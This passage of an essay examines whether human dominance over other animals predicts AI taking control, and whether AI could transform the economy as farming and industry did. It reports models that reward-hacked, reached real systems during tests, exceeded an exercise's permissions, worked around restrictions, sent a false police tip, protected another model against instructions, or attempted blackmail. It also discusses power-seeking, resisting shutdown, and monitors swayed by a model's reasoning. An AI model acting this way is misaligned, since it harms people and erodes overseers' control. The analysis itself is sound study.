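These differences provide a good defense of step 2. Teaching, imitation and language are cognitive abilities, and other animals have much less of them. Carlsmith counts such abilities as part of the explanation, so step 2 could be true even if the cultural account is correct. The evidence counts against a narrower version, in which humans came to control the planet because each of them was good at solving problems. Carlsmith also accepts that a single uneducated human without help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

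### Why did it take so long?

The writer David Chapman argues from timing in a passage from the web-book *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture. The industrial revolution then increased that power dramatically, almost certainly without any rise in innate intelligence.

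Chapman puts the change too late. According to Boyd and colleagues, people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Large mammals were in steep decline long before anyone farmed. Even Neanderthals used fire and hunted elephants, which no chimpanzee has done. But most of the objection still holds with earlier dates, because *Homo sapiens* had existed for over 200,000 years before it spread around the world.

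One possible answer is that the brain changed in some way that its size doesn't reveal. Some writers explain a burst of new culture about 50,000 years ago this way, according to the blog post *Cultural evolution and population density*. The post also describes a paper in *Science* that argues people were fully modern by 160,000 to 200,000 years ago and that culture took off later because populations became denser. Vaesen and colleagues reject the population explanation, so the cause of the delay remains uncertain. A change in the brain is a much less plausible explanation for the industrial revolution, which happened within a few generations.

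Something can be necessary for growth long before the growth becomes obvious. At a constant 3% interest, $100 grows to less than $450 after fifty years but more than $700,000 after three hundred. Similarly, human abilities could have stayed constant while the knowledge they produced kept growing. Time alone doesn't explain that growth, since chimpanzees had just as much time and built nothing comparable.

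This answer explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees, but not the difference between a modern engineer and a forager of 100,000 years ago, whose brain may have been just as good. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) places the great leap in technology between early and modern humans, and attributes it to what happened "between and around brains".

### Clever animals that control nothing

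Other animals don't show the pattern we would expect if greater intelligence generally brought control. Chimpanzees never controlled mice, as Carlsmith notes, and AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants and moths. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, and that the cleverest animal in an area does not usually control it.

The usual reply is that intelligence matters enormously only above some threshold. For example, an outbreak of an infectious disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, but a nearly identical disease can spread to a whole country if each patient infects 1.1. Knowledge may behave in the same way. A species that forgets slightly more than it discovers in each generation doesn't accumulate knowledge, while one that forgets slightly less can eventually learn enough to build cities.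 Chimpanzees could therefore be far more intelligent than mice without being more powerful.

The threshold reply is plausible and fits the evidence on culture well, but it weakens the second species argument. If humans gained control by crossing a threshold, being more intelligent than humans would not by itself be enough for AI to take control. Someone would also have to show that there is a second threshold above human ability, or that going far beyond the first has a similar effect.

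### Does AI make its users more powerful?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools allow them to change the climate. Compared with people who had no technology, they are already "superintelligent".

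AI is another of these tools, so its users gain its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They accept that machines are much faster, but think speed rarely matters outside games such as chess. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

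They also make testable predictions. They say AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams of people with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that both tasks involve a great deal of chance, and people already do them nearly as well as possible.

Chess also shows how the argument could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than follow its recommendations, so the program in effect chooses the moves. If running a company became like that, its managers would share in the AI's power only as figureheads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to become like chess, and most of their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence depends on whether they are right.

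AI models can also use tools. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that recent models use search engines, run code and call on other AI models. It compares testing them without these tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write. So the fact that humans owe their power to tools is reassuring only if people keep control of the tools.

The economist Glen Weyl says corporations, democracies and cultures are already forms of superintelligence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). Carlsmith agrees that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, but adds that AIs could form groups too. A corporation is limited by its human workers' abilities and guided by their values, and one made up entirely of AIs would have neither restraint.

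### What each explanation predicts about AI

The explanations lead to different expectations about which AI systems would be dangerous.

| Main source of human power | Expected route to power for AI | What people would need to control |
|---|---|---|
| Individual problem-solving | One very capable system could gain power quickly, even if it started with few resources | Whether anyone builds such a system, and what goals it has |
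| Cumulative culture | Many systems could gain power as they build on human knowledge and learn from one another | What the systems can remember, copy and share |
| Tools | AI would gain power as people gave it more access and authority | What the systems are allowed to do without people |

Vinding uses the cultural account to argue that people overestimate the chance of a single machine suddenly taking over. If human power came from many people exchanging knowledge over a long time, a clever machine on its own should not be able to reproduce it overnight. This is a reasonable objection to scenarios about one isolated system, but it works less well against AI that learns from everything people have written.

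Modern language models start with much of that material. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that no person could read more than a fraction of it, and that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. One copy could then pass on what it learned to the others without the errors a pupil makes when imitating a teacher. A reply to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies work towards the same goals, which would remove much of the difficulty people have in cooperating.

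Reliance on inherited knowledge could also limit AI. One commenter doubts that a language model trained in 1950 could have done very much, even with modern computers, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Written knowledge is also incomplete. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was and why they wanted one, but for about forty years they could not build one. An AI may likewise need practice, equipment or a teacher before it can use a skill it has read about. On the cultural account, how quickly AI gains power would therefore depend heavily on how much access people give it to laboratories, factories and other people, and on how much unwritten knowledge it can gain there.

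## Would AI stand to humans as humans stand to other animals?

Even if human abilities, including the ability to learn from one another, brought humans to power, AI might not stand to people as people stand to gorillas (step 4). People can, at least to some degree, influence how AI turns out, understand what it is doing and negotiate with it, whereas gorillas could do none of this with humans. An AI might also have no interest in controlling anyone.

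### People design AI

Evolution shaped human drives by favouring whatever helped people's ancestors survive and have children, whereas companies decide how to train an AI model, test it before release and can withdraw it afterwards. The rise of humans is still evidence about what greater ability makes possible, which does not depend on whether the less able side designed the more able one. Critics who conclude that it provides no evidence about AI therefore go too far. But design could well change the outcome, if developers can control how their models turn out.

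Developers train a modern model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. In *reinforcement learning*, a common kind of training, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want. A father who pays his son a pound for every book he finishes may end up with a keen reader or a boy who skips to the last page. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

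*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how staff noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. In April, it stopped adding or changing training tasks for about a month while it overhauled the system, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as reward hacking.

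To find out what such faults do, the company's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model would take long sequences of harmful actions to get a high score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's released models behaved nearly as badly. The comparison is good evidence that faulty training can cause serious misbehaviour. It also gives some support to the view that design will make the difference, because developers can try to remove a cause once they have found it.

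The record outside simulations is less encouraging. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that by the end of July, both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during safety tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer study of four such incidents. The tests ran without the usual safeguards, and the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic also found fault with the models themselves, which interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm. Its checks before release had not revealed anything so serious, and it could not find a single root cause in the training.

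Anthropic then simulated one of the situations. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack a computer. Still, reducing the rate from 80% to 30% is a kind of influence that gorillas never had over humans. It is a large improvement, but a 30% rate of severely harmful action is still too high for safe use.

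*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes a design that might work better: instead of giving machines fixed objectives, engineers would build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that its owner would like it to dig up the lawn, a gain of 10 points for her, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, a loss of 10 points. If the robot digs regardless, she gains 4 points on average. If she can stop it whenever she would hate the result, she gains 7. A robot that was certain she wanted the lawn dug up would expect no benefit from letting her stop it.

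The robot's reasoning relies on the owner knowing what she wants and acting on it. Russell accepts that people often don't. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that anyone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose.

### Would AI want control?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks the debate about existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance. The cleverest people do not usually run countries, and many have no wish to. LeCun attributes the drive to dominate to evolution in species that live in hierarchical groups, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans are clever too, but they are not social and lack this drive. LeCun therefore expects people to build AI that resembles a politician's brilliant adviser, who knows far more than the politician but is happy to let them decide.

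*AGI safety from first principles* partly supports this view. In its conclusion, Ngo writes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. If AI had the intelligence without the drive, human history would be a poor guide to what it would do.

But an AI could seek power without wanting to dominate. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to build the world's largest model railway would both benefit from more money, and both would struggle to reach their goal from prison. Similarly, an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Russell adds that people could have given the AI that goal themselves. He compares this to a genie that grants three wishes, where people always need the third wish to undo the first two.

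The history of other animals also counts against LeCun. Most of the harm people did to other species was a by-product of hunting, farming and trade. Farmers cleared forests without wanting to rule over the beetles that lived there, and the beetles would have been no safer if the farmers had had no interest in status.

The example of the adviser is less comforting than it first seems. Advisers usually depend on their bosses for a salary, and the law restrains them if they try to take over. Even so, some subordinates have ended up in charge. Stalin, for example, built much of his power in an administrative job that his rivals considered dull.

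However, an AI might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Someone who wants to get to Leeds would find it useful to own the railway, but would normally just buy a ticket. Whether an AI would pursue power depends on how large its goals are and how far it will go to achieve them. Ngo's version of the second species argument has four premises, and he is least confident in the premise that AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.

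So far, the developers' reports mostly describe models that caused trouble while trying to finish a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model went beyond what a security exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute allowed in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the four incidents it had studied earlier, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to escape oversight.

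Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases, including models that worked around restrictions to reach data. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a model that was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. It sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved killing. The tip could harm the victim's family and the police, even though it was hardly a bid for power.

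Models have occasionally acted on motives that nobody assigned. In case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic describes models that went against a user's instructions to protect another model or to steer a human co-worker. These cases count against LeCun's confidence that people will design AI to be content with a subordinate role. But they fall far short of a wish to run the world. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on its older tests of this kind, in which models resorted to blackmail.

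### How much room is there above humans?

Vinding objects that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans cannot be repeated. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next, while people have both. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. For example, going from no science of physics to one that predicts the motion of the planets very accurately was an enormous step, and further progress can only make those predictions slightly better.

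Vinding also denies that advanced AI would be as baffling to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they know a good deal that would apply to any mind. For instance, the writer Ramez Naam points out that even a civilisation of computers spread across many stars would have to wait for messages, because nothing travels faster than light.

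Vinding uses chess to estimate how much room there is for ability above the human level. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how their games will go. The table gives the figures from his 2020 essay.

| Player | Elo rating | Distance from the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | About 300 | About 2,600 below |
| Novice | About 800 | About 2,100 below |
| Expert | 2,000–2,199 | About 700–900 below |
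| Magnus Carlsen at his peak | 2,882 | – |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | About 3,600 | About 700 above |

The range of human chess ability is very wide. Computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. The range above the best human looks much smaller. The strongest chess programs are now rated around 3,600, which suggests they are close to Vinding's estimated limit. But programs earn those ratings mainly by playing one another, so their ratings are not exactly comparable with Carlsen's.

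These figures are good evidence that humans are not all bunched together near the bottom of a very long scale. They are much less reassuring about who would win. A player rated 700 points lower can expect to score about 1.5%, equivalent to three draws and 97 losses in a hundred games. The best human could therefore be near the top of the scale and still lose almost every game.

The zero-to-one argument has the same weakness. An army from 1815 already had language, mathematics and technology accumulated over thousands of years. A modern army has nothing more that Vinding would count as a zero-to-one leap, but it would easily defeat the army from 1815. AI would not need to be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees to take control from them.

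Chess is also a small, closed game, as Vinding acknowledges, and other fields may have far more room for improvement. Mathematics is a better test because it has no comparable known ceiling, and AI made major progress in it during 2026. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* reports that in May, AI refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős that mathematicians had failed to settle for eight decades. It also reports that OpenAI followed in September with a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and in October with solutions to hundreds more open questions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July.

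On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Few people expected this proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Scientific American reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis, even though Claude had just made an advance on a related question about primes. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts that in October the mathematician Terence Tao said AI still could not make headway on the problem, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. In *The fallout from the proof of the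 Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

Some details of the proof support Vinding. As far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the way the program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching further than any person could. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that another of the year's results, the August advance, had needed a "new real idea", which the AI seemed to have supplied.

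People could also confirm that the proof was right, whereas chimpanzees have no way to check anything that a human mathematician does. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and several independent checking programs had accepted them. Two of those programs have themselves been mathematically proven to be unable to accept a false proof.

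The proof is hard for people to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. He explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

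Mathematicians may understand the proof well in a year or two, perhaps with AI explaining it to them. That draft appeared two days after the proof, and a shortened version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, followed within the week. If they do understand it, Vinding and Hanson will have been right that human minds are general enough to follow much more capable ones, though only afterwards and with help.

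De Toffoli and Duede regard the achievement as empty for now, because they think a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on power, since a chainsaw can cut down a forest whether or not the gorillas living there understand how it works.

People's ability to check is a more important difference between them and gorillas. You can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it, and in principle people could demand similar proof before acting on an AI's advice. This worked for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already agreed on how to state it exactly in Lean. Nobody has an exact statement of what makes a new drug safe or an economic policy wise, so people would often have to trust the AI or wait and see what happened.

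### Could people strike a deal?

Unlike gorillas, which cannot negotiate with a mining company, people can bargain, trade, pass laws and use AI systems of their own. Some optimists argue that even an AI whose goals conflicted with human ones would therefore probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, and would be much less likely to destroy or subjugate them.

Nature has examples of all these outcomes. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists think that the wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to find near the monkeys, and that the monkeys get some protection from other predators. People are more powerful than bees but look after them because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and most people never think about plankton.

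AI and people can also talk to each other, which makes cooperation far easier. The researcher Katja Grace has asked why people do not trade with ants, which could do useful work in spaces too small for human hands. The main obstacle is that people cannot explain the job to an ant or agree on a price with it. An AI that needed a rare orchid from a remote hillside could hire a person to collect it.

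The optimists add that greater ability would not by itself make an AI more likely to attack. Wiping people out would be easier, but so would avoiding them or working with them. If people invented a device that could kill every jellyfish in the sea, they might still prefer one that kept jellyfish away from swimmers. This is a fair objection to treating ability as proof of hostility.

But a conflict would not harm both sides equally. Powerful groups often avoid fighting weaker ones because the weaker side can do a lot of damage before it loses. The further AI pulled ahead, the less damage people could do to it. The gains from trade could shrink too, since a bargain lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Farmers, for example, fed and sheltered millions of working horses until tractors could do the same work for less.

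Economists have a good reply to part of this. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time from her legal work. In the same way, people could go on selling their labour to an AI that was better than they were at everything. However, the lawyer can't copy herself. If an AI could run one more copy for a dollar an hour, it would have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, and a dollar an hour might not buy enough food to live on. People who owned land, power stations or computers would have more to offer, but only while they could stop the AI from taking their property.

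Some friendlier outcomes would also count as disempowerment. The optimists suggest that AI might keep people roughly as people keep cats, which no longer have to spend their days looking for food. A pet cat may well have a better life than a wild one, but its owner decides whether it can breed and when to put it down. People who believe humanity's potential includes choosing its own future would consider this a catastrophe even if everyone were comfortable.

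An AI that ignored people would not necessarily be safe either. Farmers and loggers have destroyed many rainforest species they never noticed. An AI with no interest in people might not harm them if it only wanted to play Go, but it could harm them greatly if it wanted the land where they grow their food.

Laws could help protect people from AI more powerful than they are. A tenant can rely on a lease because a court can force even a much richer landlord to keep to it. This works only while the court is stronger than both of them. Once an AI had become more powerful than the courts and the police, they could not force it to obey the law, so people would need to enforce limits on AI before that point.

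People can also use AI to monitor AI. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' actions, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan picked out, more than any human team could have read. The company also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour that caused the incidents. However, a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. AI monitors therefore give humans an advantage that no other animal had over humans, but they are less useful if the AI they are monitoring can persuade them.

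Ngo also argues that one modern person could not conquer the Stone Age. She might know about steel, antibiotics and gunpowder, but she would have no furnace, laboratory or allies, and she would have to sleep. A single AI surrounded by billions of people who controlled the electricity supply could be in a similar position, however clever it was.

Copying and speed could change this. Suppose an AI ran a thousand copies of itself, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one year, they would do as much work as one person in 10,000 years. They would also start in a world that already has factories, banks and people for hire. Vinding's list of leaps may be missing this one, because no person or animal has ever been able to duplicate an adult mind. But people could run thousands of copies too, and if those copies were reliable, a hostile AI would face opponents as fast as itself. Copies made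 from the same model as the hostile AI might share its faults, though.

Thinking faster would help least with work that involves waiting. A cook who thinks ten times faster still has to bake the cake for forty minutes. Crops take months to grow, and power stations take years to build. An AI that needed new factories or weapons before it could overpower people would have to wait for much of that work, which would give people some time to notice and respond.

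## How large and how fast were earlier technological transformations?

The large impacts argument starts from the premise that AI will change human society about as much as the largest changes in history did. It does not require the stronger claim that AI will be to people what people are to gorillas. Writers usually judge the large impacts premise against farming and the industrial revolution. Both changed how almost everyone lived, but they took much longer than the word "revolution" suggests.

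### What farming and industry changed

People began farming more than 10,000 years ago, independently in several parts of the world. By common estimates, the world's population grew from 5 million in 8000 BCE to roughly 800 million by the middle of the eighteenth century. Farmers could get far more food from a piece of land than foragers could. They also stayed in one place, so they could build up granaries, ploughs and herds of draft animals.

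Most people gained little from the shift to farming. If a better kind of wheat doubled the harvest in a valley of 100 people, the valley would have 200 people within a few generations, each eating about as much as before. Economists call this pattern *Malthusian*, after Thomas Malthus. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. Rulers and landowners did best, because stored grain is easy to tax. Many foragers lost their land.

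The industrial revolution broke the Malthusian pattern. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) describes the economies before it. Most production was farming, most energy came from plants, and messages travelled no faster than a ship or a horse. Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree. Coal and oil removed the limit on energy. A labourer does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work in a hard eight-hour day, and a car engine does about four times as much on a litre of petrol.

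*Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output took. Output doubled three times between the year 0 and 1765, growing about eightfold. It doubled six more times by 1995, growing about 64-fold in 230 years. Population grew only about sevenfold in that second period, so the average person became roughly nine times richer.

Many people lost out during industrialization. Power looms destroyed the livelihoods of England's handloom weavers, and enslaved people in the American South grew much of the cotton for the mills. The weavers' great-grandchildren lived longer and more comfortable lives, but these gains came too late to help the weavers.

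The change was also slow by the standards of a human life. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2017) divides it into a period that opened up the possibilities, from 1750 to 1870, and one that set the patterns of modern life, from 1870 to 2010. Garfinkel writes that coal hardly mattered to world growth before the nineteenth century. He thinks much of the growth in the previous three centuries came from wider trade and from American crops such as potatoes and maize.

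Comparing AI with the industrial revolution is complicated because "the industrial revolution" covers hundreds of inventions, along with new banks, laws and trade routes. AI Impacts objects that it isn't clear what counts as one "development", since anything looks bigger when people lump more things together. It is fairer to compare the industrial revolution with AI plus everything that people and machines do with it over the next century than with a single AI model. A single model is obviously smaller, but the combined total could easily be as large.

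### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to fit all of this history into one model, using 54 estimates of world output that start two million years ago. For nearly all of that time, nobody recorded output. But most people lived close to subsistence, so DeLong had estimated output from the number of people alive.

Hanson describes history as a series of *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy doubles at regular intervals. After each transition to a new mode, the economy doubles much more often. The table lists the modes in his preferred version of the model.

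| What grows | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times faster |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times faster |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times faster |

The date of 2020 looks odd because Hanson's model treats industrialisation as a long, smooth transition that was only about half complete when he wrote. Output was then doubling about every 15 years, and the model implied that growth would gradually speed up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

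Hanson predicted the next mode's speed by assuming that it would be faster than industry by about as much as each earlier mode was faster than the one before. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. A bakery that made 100 loaves a day and doubled its output every two weeks would be making almost seven billion a day after a year.

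The close agreement between these three numbers is misleading. They come from only three transitions, and one of those is the change from growing brains to growing economies, which Hanson says are not directly comparable. That leaves two transitions between economies. Hanson also fitted a second model, which adds four growth curves together and matches the data almost as well. It gives a next doubling time between about 18 days and four years.

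The timing is even less certain. Hanson's preferred model put the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on his assumptions. He also checked what each model would have predicted in 1900 for growth in output by 2000. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

Growth since then has not supported Hanson's preferred model either. The model implied that growth would speed up, but world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to David Roodman's work for Open Philanthropy, so growth was slower than when Hanson wrote. In the summary of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. That is about right. Economies have sped up enormously before, but two examples cannot establish how large the next speed-up would be.

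### Did growth speed up steadily?

A rival view is that growth has accelerated continuously, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were only the noticeable parts of one long trend. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth accelerates because more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, the curve is *hyperbolic*. For example, an economy that grows by 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. It then grows by 2% a year, so the next doubling takes about 35 years, and the one after that about 17. The total never exceeds 140 years however many doublings there are, so output would become infinite within that time.

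That cannot happen, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down at some point. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that projected an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026, the date given in its title. That date has now passed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that the trend from 1300 to 1950 would have reached infinity in the late twentieth century. Growth slowed instead. According to Christiano's list, the fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975.

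Garfinkel examined whether the hyperbolic trend had existed at all and found very little evidence for it before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson's estimates for farming use the same figures, and he calls the data on early farming "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

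A calculation in Christiano's reply to Garfinkel shows how much depends on these guesses. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied output 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives about 100-fold growth, which is quite plausible. A mistake about the population of the Roman Empire and Han China could therefore make growth appear to have sped up when it had not.

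Christiano accepts that the early data are unreliable but still thinks steady acceleration is the simpler explanation and fits growth since 1500 much better than separate growth modes do. Garfinkel replies that growth since 1500 could equally be one messy transition lasting a few centuries. He points out that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Roodman, who built a sophisticated model of accelerating growth, concedes in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to help.

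Everyone in this dispute agrees that the industrial revolution greatly increased growth, but they disagree about whether the past contains a trend that makes another increase likely. Garfinkel's criticism removes most of the support for a smooth trend, but it does not rule out another jump. Christiano himself concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the history, which he considers a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

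### Could AI make the economy explode?

Economists who take explosive growth seriously usually mean growth of about 30% a year, which would double the world economy roughly every two and a half years. The main argument for it starts from Kremer's cycle of people and ideas. The cycle weakened when families stopped having more children as they got richer, so extra wealth no longer produced many extra inventors. AI could restart it, since a company that makes more money can buy more computers to run more AI workers.

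Christiano describes how an automated part of the economy might show up in growth statistics. If it doubled every year or two, it would barely matter at first. Once it reached 10% of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would add about 10.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy considers several objections. Growth of 30% is far outside anything in the record, no part of the economy had shown explosive growth when he wrote, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The last is the most serious. If a restaurant needs half an hour to cook each meal and half an hour to serve it, a kitchen that cooks instantly only doubles the number of meals, because serving becomes the *bottleneck*, the slow step that limits the whole process. Across the economy, bottlenecks could include building sites, clinical trials and planning permission.

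Davidson answers the objection based on the historical record by noting that growth rates rose greatly over history and have been steady only since about 1900. He thinks 120 steady years are too few to rule out another increase. This is a reasonable argument for taking the possibility of explosive growth seriously, but it gives no particular reason to expect it soon.

The latest productivity figures are much less dramatic. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) points out that if annual growth in US productivity rose from 1.5% to 2.2% and stayed there, output per person would be 7% higher after ten years than otherwise. That would be a substantial gain, but productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. Syverson says it isn't yet clear whether AI is causing the current acceleration, though this becomes more plausible the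 longer the acceleration lasts.

Even optimistic economists have mostly argued about small changes in productivity growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts how Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity would grow by at least 1.8% a year in the 2020s, thanks largely to AI. Robert Gordon doubted it because the average for the 2010s was 1.1%. Brynjolfsson could be right by a wide margin even if AI turned out to be far less important than the industrial revolution.

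Studies of individual tasks find larger gains. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI raised output by half in marketing, about a quarter in software development and roughly a seventh in customer support. These gains have a small effect on the whole economy because most work consists of other tasks, and because gains are smaller in tasks that need deeper reasoning.

### How often does technology jump?

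Abrupt improvement in a technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect on the economy. AI Impacts spent several years looking for abrupt improvements. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

For each measure, the team calculated how fast it had been improving, then how many years of progress at that rate each new record represented. For example, if a record had been rising by one kilogram every ten years, a jump of 12 kilograms would represent 120 years of progress. The team found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of earlier progress, and the table lists five of them.

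| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure about 13 m | 62.5 m |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Over a week to send a short message | A matter of hours |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Highest shot about 1 mile | About 25 miles |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to about twice as powerful as TNT by weight | About 4,500 times as powerful |
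| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 14 hours to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes |

Another five events clearly amounted to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 more broke from trends too irregular for Grace to be confident the jump was real. About a third of the measures had at least one large, clear jump.

We cannot infer from that share how often technologies jump in general, because the team searched for jumps instead of choosing measures at random. In 2015 it offered rewards for suggesting promising cases. Grace acknowledges the problem and says the figure could at best be an upper limit. Critics have raised the same problem with lessons other writers draw from these cases, and point out that computers, guns and mobile phones all developed without such jumps.

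The jumps were also a poor guide to a technology's importance. The list included the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years, and left out penicillin and the printing press. Jumps were far more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but Grace found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

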